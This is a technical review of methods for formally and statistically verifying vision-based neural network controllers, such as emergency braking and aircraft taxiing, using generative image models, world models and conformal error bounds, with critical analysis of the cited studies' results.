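Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another controls the brakes using the estimate and the true speed. The GAN that replaces the camera takes the distance and four latent numbers as input. The grid has 10,000 cells.

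They ran 5,000 simulations from each cell and counted the cell as unsafe if any simulation ended in a collision. They then tried to prove the remaining cells safe. The next table shows the number of cells in each group.

| Images and control rate | Unsafe in simulation | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 20 per second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
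| Grey, 10 per second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Grey, 5 per second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Colour, 10 per second | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

The one-step method could not prove any cell safe at 20 images per second, even one where the car is almost at rest 60 metres away. The slowest cells cover speeds from 0 to 0.3 metres per second. In a twentieth of a second, a car at the top of this range may slow only to 0.17 metres per second, and the method rounds its speed back up to 0.3. Some of the possible positions also cross into the next distance cell, so in the analysis the car keeps moving forward until it collides. With a slower control rate, the car's speed and position change more between roundings, so more cells could be proved safe even though the car braked slightly worse.

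The physics of the car puts these counts in proportion. Akinwande and colleagues read its constants from the released model: it decelerates at 2.53 m/s² without braking and at 7.93 m/s² with full braking. At speed v and deceleration a, it stops in about v²/(2a) metres. From 20 metres per second, that is 25 metres with full braking and 79 metres with none. Over the whole grid,

- in about 32% of states, the car collides even with full braking
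- in about 39% of states, it stops in time without any braking

The camera can therefore affect the outcome in only about 30% of states. At 20 images per second, the three-step method proved 2,669 cells, fewer than the roughly 3,900 that need no braking.

The images also vary very little in this benchmark. The GAN's four latent numbers follow a standard normal distribution in training, but the proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01. All four numbers fall in that range in about 4 of every billion random draws. At each distance, the proof probably covers little more than one image.

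### One image per state

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the latent vector in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, so their surrogate generates exactly one image for each state. They argue that latent variables with no physical meaning have no natural limits, and that wide limits make the reachable set extremely large.

They tested this on three simple simulations: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill, and swinging a pendulum upright. They divided the starting states into between 3,600 and 6,400 cells and tried to prove for each cell that the system is at its goal after 20 steps. They also ran 100 simulations from each cell with the simulator's own images. Of the cells where every run succeeded, the verifier proved 85% for the pole, 96% for the car and 93% for the pendulum. With a GAN whose latents ranged from −0.8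 to 0.8, it proved 76% for both the pole and the pendulum. The paper's explanation of the GAN's figures for the car doesn't match those figures.

A later version, retitled *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, adds a braking system and finds reachable sets 2 to 637 times smaller than with a GAN. On average, between two thirds and four fifths of the remaining excess came from bounding the generator and controller, and the rest from the equations of motion. For the braking system, the best method still left 56% of the starting region undecided after 800 seconds when brake strength and the car's base deceleration were also uncertain.

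These comparisons favor a model without latents because, in the three simple simulations, the image depends only on the state, so a GAN's latents add variation that the simulated images don't have. On a road, the same distance to a stopped car gives different images at noon and at dusk. A model with one image per state can't produce both, and if its training data contain both, minimizing reconstruction error pushes it towards an average of the two. Its reachable sets would then be smaller partly because they leave out real variation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may fail under large changes in lighting.

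The first version adds a statistical allowance for the model's errors. It runs the simulation with real and with generated images from the same random starting states, and records the largest gap between the two paths. It then finds a limit that covers 95% of these gaps and enlarges the final reachable set by that much. This lowered the share of successful cells that the verifier could prove from 85% to 13% for the pole and from 93% to 65% for the pendulum, but only from 96% to 94% for the car. The 95% applies to a starting state drawn at random from the whole region, so the exceptions may cluster in a few cells. It also applies only to conditions like those in the sampled runs. The later version drops this step and leaves it to future work.

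### Latents with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latents but make them represent measurable conditions. Their world model for the colour version of the braking problem has one latent, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0° to 90°. A proof over this range covers every solar altitude in the model, whereas the limits on a GAN's latents don't correspond to any known range of conditions.

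They recorded 240 drives in a driving simulator, each with the sun at a fixed height, and held out 50 for testing. The table compares generated images with held-out simulator images. Lower pixel error and higher structural similarity are better.

| Problem | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
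| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The taxiing results are the most convincing because all three models learned from the same set of images. For braking, the test images and the world model's training images come from separate drives in the same simulated town. The GANs' training data are unpublished, so the GANs may have learned from somewhat different scenes.

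Akinwande and colleagues also developed a stronger verification procedure, which tries several methods on each cell:

1. Simulate thousands of random runs. A single collision falsifies the cell.
2. Compute the reachable set step by step, tuning the bounds and splitting the cell into smaller ones where necessary.
3. Unroll several steps at once, as Cai and colleagues do.
4. Follow the reachable set to an intermediate step, then work backwards from a collision to show that no state in the set can lead to one in the time left.

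The last method can save a lot of work. For example, a car at 10 metres per second stops in about 20 metres without braking. Once every reachable state has at most that speed and at least 21 metres to go, the verifier doesn't need to follow the car any further.

| Surrogate | Verification method | Proved | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
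| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

On the grey problem, the new procedure resolved every cell. The backward method produced 3,774 of the 6,536 proofs, and unrolling produced only 3. Nearly all the computing time was spent on cells that the earlier method had left unresolved. This is a major advance in verification, but it shows little about changes in lighting because the GAN, taken from Cai and colleagues, has a very narrow latent range.

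The colour result covers the sun's full range of altitudes. It is incomplete mainly because Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. They estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. In at least 800 of the 4,677 proved cells, the car has to brake to avoid a collision, so those proofs depend on how the controller responds to the images. The controller uses a convolutional perception head instead of the benchmark's original attention head.

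The procedure computes its bounds in 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that the bounds are sound against rounding errors. Also, no formal guarantee connects the world model to a real camera.

### Sampling the starting states

A grid becomes impractical when the state has more variables. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and four give 100 million. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, avoid the grid by drawing N starting states at random. For each one, a verifier tries to prove that the vehicle stays safe for K steps, whatever values the latents take. If it succeeds for V of them, then with confidence 1 − δ,

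P(a random starting state is safe) ≥ V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

The guarantee is semi-probabilistic because it relies on a random sample of starting states but covers the worst case over the latents. Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states, which gives a margin of error of about 0.03 at 95% confidence. If the verifier succeeded for all 2,000, at least 97% of starting states would be safe at that confidence level. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many variables the state has. However, any unsafe states could all lie in one region of the state space, and the bound holds only if the vehicle in use starts from the same distribution of states as the sample.

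To extend the guarantee to the real camera, Ma and colleagues assume that in every state, each real image lies within a distance ε of some image the generator can produce for that state. The verifier must then allow for errors of up to ε in every image. They treat the assumption as achievable with enough training data and a flexible enough generator, but they report no measured value of ε.

They also train controllers to be easier to verify. They penalise wide bounds on the vehicle's distance from the lane centre in the training loss, sample hard-to-verify states more often, and gradually increase the number of steps K. In simulated taxiing, simulated lane following and lane following with a one-tenth-scale car, the resulting controllers had higher guaranteed safety than three alternatives, with similar driving performance. The images were again only 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator for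 the small car was pretrained in simulation and then adjusted on just 400 labelled photographs, so the assumption about every real image is hard to support there.

### Regions defined by steering commands

All of these methods require the physical state for each training image. SEVIN, the framework Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) present in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, requires only the steering command. It trains a variational autoencoder with 8 latent variables on images from a simulated car, groups the encoded images by steering command, and draws a convex shape around the central part of each group. The verifier then checks whether the controller's command stays in the group's range for every image generated from a point in that shape.

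For unaltered images, SEVIN proved all five properties for two controllers, each in under a second. With brightness changes of up to 20%, the smaller controller failed the property for commands between 0.1 and 0.4. The larger controller, a ResNet-18, passed every test with brightness changes of up to 40% and failed two of the five at 50%. It also passed all the tests with motion blur.

The formal definition groups images by the range that the controller's own command falls in. The proofs therefore show that the controller behaves consistently between the images in each group, but it could be consistently wrong. The shapes must also leave gaps. The verifier proved that commands are at most 0.1 in one shape and at least 0.1 in the next, so any image in both shapes must produce a command of exactly 0.1. The shapes can therefore hardly overlap, and images close to the boundary between them probably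 fall outside both.

SEVIN also checks one image at a time. Parameshwaran and Wang leave the car's motion, and so the closed loop, to future work.

### Lighting that can change at every step

The closed-loop methods with latents let the latent vector change at every step, so in the colour braking problem the sun can jump between the horizon and directly overhead twenty times a second. In reality, the sun's height barely changes while a car brakes, and Akinwande and colleagues held it fixed during each of their recorded drives.

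A proof is still valid in this case because it covers every sequence of sun heights, including constant ones. But a counterexample may not be valid. Suppose a low sun makes the network overestimate distances above 30 metres, and a high sun makes it overestimate distances below 30 metres. Each error delays braking enough to use up 3 metres, and the car has 5 metres to spare. If the sun stays at one height, only one of the errors occurs and the car stops in time. If its height can jump, both occur, the car needs 6 metres, and the verifier reports a collision that could not happen.

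In the colour benchmark, jumps of the sun could explain at most about 300 of the 3,498 falsified cells, because even full braking can't prevent a collision in at least 3,200 cells. The jumps may also have made some of the safe cells harder to verify.

A verifier can rule out such jumps by treating the sun's height as part of the state and requiring it to stay constant. Dividing the height into 10 intervals would turn 10,000 cells into 100,000, although each would involve a much narrower range of images. With unrolling, all the copies of the generator in one block can instead share a single latent vector. This takes less computation and reduces the number of inputs, but it is only a partial solution because the sun could still jump between blocks.

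Some latents should change over time. In the taxiing study, the latents represent the dashes of the centre line, which come in and out of view as the aircraft moves. Sensor noise also changes with every image.

For statistical guarantees, the more dangerous mistake is to treat lasting conditions as if they changed at random from image to image. Suppose a network misjudges 5% of images and a collision requires 20 misjudged images in a row. If the errors were independent, the probability of this would be about 10⁻²⁶. If they all occur when the sun is low, it could be as high as 5%. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the worst case over the latents and treating only the starting state as random.

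## Whether the images in a certified region are realistic and keep their label

Suppose a verifier proves that a classifier labels every image in a latent region "5". If some of those images are garbled, the proof still holds for the rest because it covers every image in the region. But if some clearly show a 6, the verifier has proved that the classifier gets them wrong.

Garbled images and wrong labels both make a failed verification harder to interpret. The verifier has to prove the property for the garbled images too, so its counterexample may be an image that no camera would take. Wrong labels make good classifiers fail, because a classifier that answers "6" for an image of a 6 violates a specification that requires a different label.

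Unrealistic images also matter for certificates that allow some errors, such as Mirman and colleagues' bounds on the share of a segment that a classifier gets right. Suppose this share is 95% and half of the segment is unrealistic. If all the errors fall in the realistic half, the classifier is right on only 90% of the realistic images.

### Where the labels come from

Most specifications for classifiers apply the starting image's label to the whole region. That label can be wrong if some of the generated images belong to another class. Yuan and colleagues gave two possible cases, a face that changes gender as it turns and a 30° rotation that passes through 90°, but didn't measure how often they happen. Whether such changes make the label wrong depends on the task. A change of gender makes it wrong for a gender classifier but not for a glasses detector, and a 90° rotation makes it wrong for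 a letter classifier if it turns an N into a Z.

Moving along a latent direction that controls only one attribute avoids unrelated changes, but it can still change the correct label. For example, rotating a 6 by 180° turns it into a 9. Someone therefore has to decide how far along the direction the original label remains correct.

A ball in latent space extends in every direction, so it can include vectors that generate images of another class. For example, if a generator produces whole images from latent vectors and the encodings of a 5 and a 6 are 3 apart, balls of radius 1.6 around them overlap. One specification requires the classifier to label an image from the overlap "5" and the other requires "6", so no classifier can satisfy both.

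When the generator takes a physical state as input, that state supplies the label. In the taxiing study by Katz and colleagues, the discriminator receives the aircraft's state along with each image, so training penalises the generator for drawing a realistic runway as seen from the wrong position. Small errors can remain, but they matter less for a numerical label than for a class label. If the verifier proves that a distance estimate is within 0.25 metres of the distance given to the generator, and the generator draws the scene at most 0.1 metres off, then the estimate is within 0.35 metres of the distance shown in the image.

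Katz and colleagues compared the controller's estimates on real and generated images of known states and found similar errors. Simulated taxi runs from nine starting positions also followed similar paths with both kinds of image. These results are useful evidence that the labels are about right, but they rely on the network under test. If its estimates don't depend on a feature that the generator draws in the wrong place, comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

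People or another model can also judge what each generated image shows. This doesn't assume that the change preserved the label, but people can judge only a sample of the region, and both people and models make mistakes.

### How often generated images keep their label

Software testers face the same problem, because many of their tools alter an image with a known label on the assumption that the label still applies. Riccio and Tonella (2022) checked this assumption for five tools in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. The assumed label was always "5" for handwritten digits and house numbers, and "pizza" for ImageNet photographs. Each tool searched for images that the classifier labelled differently, and produced 100 for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet.

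Two people from a pool of 220 then looked at each image and either chose a class or marked the image as outside the domain. Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both chose a class, and discarded images on which they disagreed. In the table, "kept" is the percentage of valid images that still showed the original class.

| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits: valid / kept | House numbers: valid / kept | ImageNet: valid / kept |
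|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Latent vector | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of the generator | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Control points of a line drawing | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

The most relevant result for latent regions comes from the house-number images that Sinvad generated. People recognised 90% of them as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, which was their label.

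These percentages don't measure how much of a latent region has the wrong label, because the tools kept only images that the classifier had labelled differently. A good classifier changes its answer when the digit changes, so the search tends to find images of other digits. Suppose 1% of a region shows another digit, and the classifier labels all of those images correctly but mislabels 0.1% of the rest. About 91% of the images that violate the specification then show another digit, even though 99% of the region still shows the original one. A random sample, like the one in which Fijalkow and Gupta found 4 bad digits out of 100, better represents the whole region.

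A certificate that covers a whole region requires every image in it to keep its label. If even 1% of the images do not, a classifier that is always right would fail verification, and most of the counterexamples would be labelling errors.

In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with newer generators. Their tool, HyNeA, attaches a trainable network to a fixed diffusion model and adjusts that network for each image in small steps until the classifier makes a chosen mistake. They compared it with GIFTbench, which recombines a diffusion model's latent vectors and adds noise to them, and with Mimicry, which mixes two latent vectors of a GAN. People judged whether the original class was still present and rated how realistic the images looked.

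| Tool | Original class still present | Realism, from 0 to 1 | Unsure about the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 78.7% | 0.750 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 46.3% | 0.438 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 28.7% | 0.388 | 7.5% |

Mimicry moves from an image of one class towards the class that the classifier ranks second, so its low score is a rough measure of how interpolation can change a label. GIFTbench and HyNeA both use diffusion models, so the type of generator doesn't explain HyNeA's better score. HyNeA may have scored better because its images stayed much closer to the originals. The study is small, with 20 valid responses, and agreement between the participants was only fair. They saw 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry but only 4 from GIFTbench.

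*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate, but for all edited images, not only those that misled the network. Its method uses a diffusion-based image editor to change one feature of a scene, such as the background or the colour of the car ahead. The correct answer comes from a written requirement, for example that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. An edited image is a fair test if the requirement's condition is still true.

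On average, 93.4% of the edits met this standard, with 91.3% for simulated driving, 95.5% for a test rover and 99.7% for photographs of Mars. Mozumder and colleagues used classifiers they had trained to judge the driving and rover images, and a vision-language model to judge the Mars images. They inspected some samples themselves from the lowest-scoring driving requirement, including a group in which 71.4% of edits met the standard, and concluded that the classifiers had rejected acceptable images.

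The driving classifiers had an average accuracy of 94.5%. If they were equally likely to err in either direction, a true rate of about 96% would produce the reported 91.3%. The true rate could also be lower than reported, because classifiers may be less accurate on edited images than on their test images.

Even when classifiers reject some of the edited images, the rejection rate can show that many failures are real. One requirement is that the car accelerates at a green light when the road ahead is clear. After edits to the background, the network failed 63.7% of these tests, while the classifiers rejected 15.7% of the images. If the classifiers were right, at least 48% of the edited images were valid tests that the network failed.

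### Trimming the region and filtering images

One remedy is to remove the part of the latent region that produces bad images. Katz and colleagues did this after examining their first verification results. They cut the range of both latent numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, which keeps 64% of the original square. They then remeasured the distance from the training images to the closest generated ones and found that it had not grown much.

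Trimming removes much more of the volume in higher dimensions. The same cut in 32 dimensions would keep only 0.08% of it. Trimming can also remove real failures along with the flawed images, which would turn a refuted property into a proved one. To reduce this risk, people can judge the images before they know how the network responds to them.

Riccio and Tonella suggest a related reason for some of Sinvad's poor results. Sinvad doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. Feature Perturbations does, and it did better on house numbers and photographs, but nearly half of its valid handwritten digits still changed class. Staying within that range may make images more realistic, but it doesn't ensure that they keep their label.

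A filter leaves the region unchanged and requires the property to hold only for typical images. Xie and colleagues, for example, treat an image as typical if an autoencoder's reconstruction error on it is within a set limit.

In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues argue that tools without a model of the input distribution waste effort on irrelevant inputs and report false violations. They tested seven tools with 93 distribution models and found that the resulting counterexamples were much more representative of the data, although performance varied by domain, model and tool.

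Riccio and Tonella found that two such filters, SelfOracle and DAIV, agreed with people on whether an image was valid in only 78% of cases. Both filters train a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images and reject images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. SelfOracle sets its threshold so that it should reject only 0.01% of ordinary images. DAIV chooses the threshold that best separates ordinary images from a second collection, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier.

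Both filters accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, although few of the valid ones still showed a 5. A 6 is as typical a digit as a 5, so checking that an image is typical doesn't reveal that its label has changed. DAIV also rejected 63% of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, although people found all of them readable. The original digits have a completely black background, and DLFuzz often adds noise to it. If a filter in a specification wrongly rejects readable images, the certificate doesn't cover them.

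### Checking images by eye

A person can usually see when a counterexample shows a 6 instead of a 5, and can then discard it. The verifier also has to exclude nearby latent vectors, or it may return an almost identical image.

Checking only counterexamples misses the more dangerous mistakes. If the generator produces a 6 in a region labeled "5" and the classifier outputs "5", the result satisfies the specification, so the verifier never returns that image. Someone therefore also has to inspect random images from certified regions. If 300 random images from a region all have the right label, then with 95% confidence less than 1% of the images drawn from that region have the wrong label.

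This gives much less certainty than the proof, and people don't always agree. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two assessors judging whether house-number images were valid agreed in only 68% to 76% of cases, depending on the tool. A specification could leave out images that people disagree about or accept several answers for them.

### Proving that the generator meets a specification

Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, apply a verifier to the generator itself. Their generators produce paths for a vehicle or drone instead of images. The specification is a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions over time, such as always staying clear of obstacles and eventually reaching a goal. The method has four steps:

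1. Choose a random latent vector and adjust it by gradient ascent until its path satisfies the formula by as wide a margin as possible.
2. Draw a small box around this vector and try to prove that every latent vector in the box produces a path that satisfies the formula.
3. Enlarge the box and repeat the proof until it fails or the box runs into another one.
4. Start again from other random vectors, then restrict the generator to the boxes that passed.

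Within these boxes, latent vectors keep the same relative probabilities as in the original model. The next table shows how often a GAN's paths satisfied the specification. Ordinary guidance uses gradient ascent for every path but doesn't prove anything.

| Task | Original GAN | Ordinary guidance | Certified guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Crossroads | 27% | 72% | 100% |
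| Obstacles | 11% | 96% | 100% |
| Drone in a city | 47% | 99% | 100% |

A generative model can produce invalid outputs even when all its training data is valid. In the obstacle task, every training path satisfied the specification, but 89% of the original GAN's paths violated it.

Each run of the verifier took about 2 minutes for a GAN and 2 hours for a diffusion model with only six steps. The diffusion model for the drone task was too large to verify.

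The same idea could ensure that the images in a certified region keep their label. A verifier would first find boxes in which every generated image meets a specification, then check the network under test only on those boxes. However, the specification has to be a formula that the verifier can evaluate. A path consists of coordinates, so its distance from a wall is easy to compute, but no simple formula describes which images show a 5. A second classifier could replace the formula, as in the specifications Xie and colleagues proposed, but the proof would then show only that the two networks agree.

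The certified boxes also cover only a small part of the latent space, so this approach leaves out many good images along with the bad ones.

### Certified regions that contain no sentences

This problem is harder for verifiers of text classifiers. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that has to admit it isn't human when a user asks. The classifier should detect this question however the user phrases it. An embedding function turns each sentence into a vector, and the verifier proves that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a region around that vector.

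Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in such a region correspond to valid sentences. A certificate for a region that contains no sentences is true but has no practical use. Casadio and colleagues found that larger balls contain more new sentences than smaller ones but are harder to verify. They got better results on both counts by embedding a sentence together with several variations of it and fitting a rotated box around the embeddings. The improvement came partly from the region's size and partly from its shape.

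Wrong labels also occur in text. In one example, a user says they like to chat to a human and asks whether the chatbot is one. The language model Vicuna rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of that sentence lies in the certified region, the verifier has proved that the classifier mislabels it. Casadio and colleagues propose a measure of how often this happens and use human evaluation and automatic similarity scores to improve the quality of the variations.

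With an image generator, a reviewer can pick any vector in the region and look at the image it produces. A sentence embedding function has no inverse that turns every vector back into a sentence, so a reviewer can only embed sentences they already have and check whether they fall in the region.

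## Whether the generator covers the images the system will meet

A generator whose images are all realistic and correctly labelled can still leave out some of the images a camera will take. A certificate doesn't apply to the missing images, so a system can be unsafe even if the proof is correct. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that their aircraft returns to the centre of the runway, but they trained their generator on only one 200-metre stretch of it. If the generator never produces images with skid marks, the proof doesn't cover how the aircraft steers when there are some.

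A proof covers only the images that the generator produces from the latent region used in the proof. For example, Cai and colleagues' braking proofs use a very narrow latent range, which excludes nearly all of the latent vectors their GAN was trained on.

### Distance to the nearest generated image

Katz and colleagues measured coverage using the distance from each real runway image to the closest generated one. Recall at distance r is the share of real images that have a generated image within r. They plotted recall for every r, so a reader can look up the share for whatever distance a proof allows.

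A verifier searches the whole latent region, so a large distance between the image and the closest output shows that the generator cannot produce a close match from that region. Gradient descent can get stuck and return a large distance even when a closer output exists.

Measuring recall revealed the mode collapse in the small generator trained directly against the discriminator. The distances between images and their closest generated matches were larger and more spread out than for the distilled generator. For the worst-matched image, even the closest match lacked large parts of the painted centre line. A discriminator that evaluates images one at a time might not detect this, since a view between two dashes is a realistic picture of a runway.

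The measurement's main weakness is that it used the training images. A generator that had memorised them would get perfect recall and might still miss every new image. Measuring recall on images kept out of training would avoid this problem.

### Why a small distance can mislead

Euclidean distance also treats all pixels alike. In an image of 128 pixels, turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, and so does brightening every pixel by about 0.09. The first change could remove the only visible piece of an edge line, while the second might not affect the steering.

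In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar images or outputs indicate that a network relies on the same parts of a real scene and its generated counterpart. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount, and recorded how much each pixel changed, which gives a map of the parts of the image the output relies on. They then compared the maps for matching real and generated road scenes, using ten diffusion-based generators and three networks, one each for steering, marking the drivable area and marking lane lines.

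For all three networks, generators' scores on image or output similarity correlated at most weakly, and inconsistently, with their scores on the similarity of these maps. In a separate check, Safaei and colleagues planted a difference in the evidence, which appeared in the maps but not in the outputs.

A certificate depends only on the output being right, so relying on different features in the real and generated versions of a checked image doesn't invalidate it. But the check is then a poorer guide to other images. If a steering network relies on lane markings in real images and on the sky in generated ones, the two outputs may agree until the markings wear away. The maps are noisy and depend on the search settings, so they are better for finding problems than for ruling them out.

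### The theorems about learned perturbation sets

Wong and Kolter proved two theorems about how well a conditional variational autoencoder covers real changes. Both concern a pair of images, x and its changed version x̃, and assume that training has met two limits for that pair:

- The average squared error of the reconstruction is at most D, where the average is over latent vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution.
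- In each latent dimension i, twice the KL divergence between the encoder's and the prior's distributions is at most Kᵢ.

They also assume that both distributions are normal with independent entries. Let r be the radius of the ball that contains a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. The first theorem states that some latent vector z satisfies both

‖z‖ ≤ Br + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ)

‖G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) − x̃‖² ≤ D / (1 − α)

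Here B is the largest ratio between the encoder's and the prior's standard deviations that the limits Kᵢ allow. The proof starts from a ball around the encoder's mean that contains a share 1 − α of the encoder's distribution. At least one vector in this ball must give an error of at most D/(1 − α), because otherwise the ball alone would bring the average error above D. The bound on ‖z‖ then limits how far that vector can lie from the prior's mean, which is the centre of the learned set.

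The second theorem bounds the average error over the images in the set instead of the smallest error. If the latent vector is drawn at random from within radius r of the centre, the expected squared error is at most H·D/(1 − α), where H grows exponentially with r and the limits Kᵢ. Wong and Kolter use this to justify sampling extra training images from the set. The first theorem is the relevant one for coverage, because coverage needs only one good match in the set.

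Even that theorem may not apply to the set a verifier uses. In the damaged-photograph model, the average KL divergence on test pairs was 69.3. With about 500 latent dimensions and 1 − α = ½, r is about 22, and B is at least 1.4. The theorem then guarantees a match only within a radius of about 43, but the set's radius is 28. Wong and Kolter's direct measurement is better evidence. They searched the set for the closest match to each test image and found an average squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for random draws.

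Some images can have large errors even when the average error is small. If the average is 0.005, up to 1% of images could have an error of 0.5 or more. Wong and Kolter warn of a similar problem for errors within the learned set, and give an example in which the average tends to zero while the maximum grows without limit.

Wu and colleagues describe the first theorem as holding with high probability, but its 1 − α is a share of latent vectors, not of images. The theorem guarantees that a close match exists for any pair that meets the limits, but it guarantees nothing for other pairs, and nobody can check in advance whether a future photograph will meet the limits. Suppose 99.9% of pairs from the training distribution meet the limits and the rest all show heavy snow at night. The guarantee could then apply to hardly any of the images from a drive on a winter night.

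### What 10,000 covered images establish

Held-out images give a limit on the uncovered share without any assumption about how the generator works. Suppose a developer fixes the distance r that the proof can tolerate, draws 10,000 independent images, and finds that all of them are covered. If the true uncovered share is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

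p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10000) ≈ 0.0003

With 95% confidence, at most about 3 in 10,000 images are uncovered. The controller in the emergency braking benchmark receives 20 images a second, or 72,000 an hour, so this limit amounts to about 22 uncovered images an hour. If the developer had found 5 uncovered images among the 10,000, the limit would be about 76 an hour. To get the limit below one an hour, the developer would have to check roughly 216,000 images and find none uncovered.

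The network may still get an uncovered image right. But uncovered images may occur in a row, since their causes, such as low sun or a dirty lens, tend to last. Twenty-two in a row would leave a vehicle without a guarantee for 1.1 seconds. The same limit would allow one full hour without coverage in every 3,300 hours.

Independence is hard to achieve for the same reason. At 20 images a second, 10,000 consecutive frames cover a little over eight minutes of driving, probably on one road in one kind of weather. Taking one frame from each of 10,000 drives would come much closer to independence. Even then, the limit applies only if the system will meet the same mixture of conditions as in the sample. Akinwande and colleagues measure their world models on held-out images, but these all come from simulators, so the results give no such limit for a real camera.

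### Bounding the perception error directly

Some methods leave out the generator and use real data to bound the error of the network that estimates the state. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write the network's output as

estimate = true value + error

If the error has a known limit, a verifier can compute the reachable states from the equations of motion and the controller, without a model of the camera. One reason Geng and colleagues give for this approach is that the validity of generative models is doubtful.

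Conformal prediction sets the limit by sorting the N measured errors in increasing order and taking the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, the limit is the 95th error. A new error stays within this limit with probability at least 1 − α if it is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. This guarantee does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

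A control loop needs a limit that holds at every step. The simplest way to get one is a union bound, which divides α among the steps. For 200 steps and α = 0.05, each step gets 0.00025, so the developer needs at least 3,999 recorded runs. With exactly 3,999, the limit at each step is the largest error observed at that step. Such limits can be very loose. Geng and colleagues tighten them by dividing the state space into regions with separate limits, since a camera might blur images only at high speed, for example. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, the regional limits gave much smaller reachable sets than an earlier method whose limits vary with time.

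The guarantee is for a random run under the same conditions as the recorded ones. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a way to test whether a new environment still fits the model behind a proof:

1. Divide the states into tiles. In each tile, record how often the network makes errors of each size, and compute a confidence interval for each frequency.
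2. Combine these intervals with the equations of motion to form an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. A model checker finds the lowest probability of success, 1 − β, that these ranges allow.
3. Collect new data in the environment where the system will operate. In each tile, compute how probable it is, given the new data, that the true error frequencies lie within the old intervals.

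The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the old model describes the new environment, and if it does, the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. A poor match lowers 1 − γ rather than invalidating the guarantee.

Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that has to come within 2 units of a target whose position it can only estimate. The proved probability of success ranged from 0.69 to 0.84, depending on the starting point. In four data sets from the original environment, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where the position estimates were biased, it was 0. However, the smallest bias was 2.45 units, more than the radius of the target area, and it cut the success rate from 100% to about 50%. They left out smaller biases because they couldn't classify them conclusively, so the results don't show whether the method detects subtle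 changes.

The reported confidence is also the median over all tiles, while the guarantee requires the new environment to match in every tile. The paper suggests using the lowest value as a conservative alternative, but that isn't strict enough either. If each of the agent's 576 tiles independently had a 99% chance of matching, the chance that all matched would be only about 0.3%.

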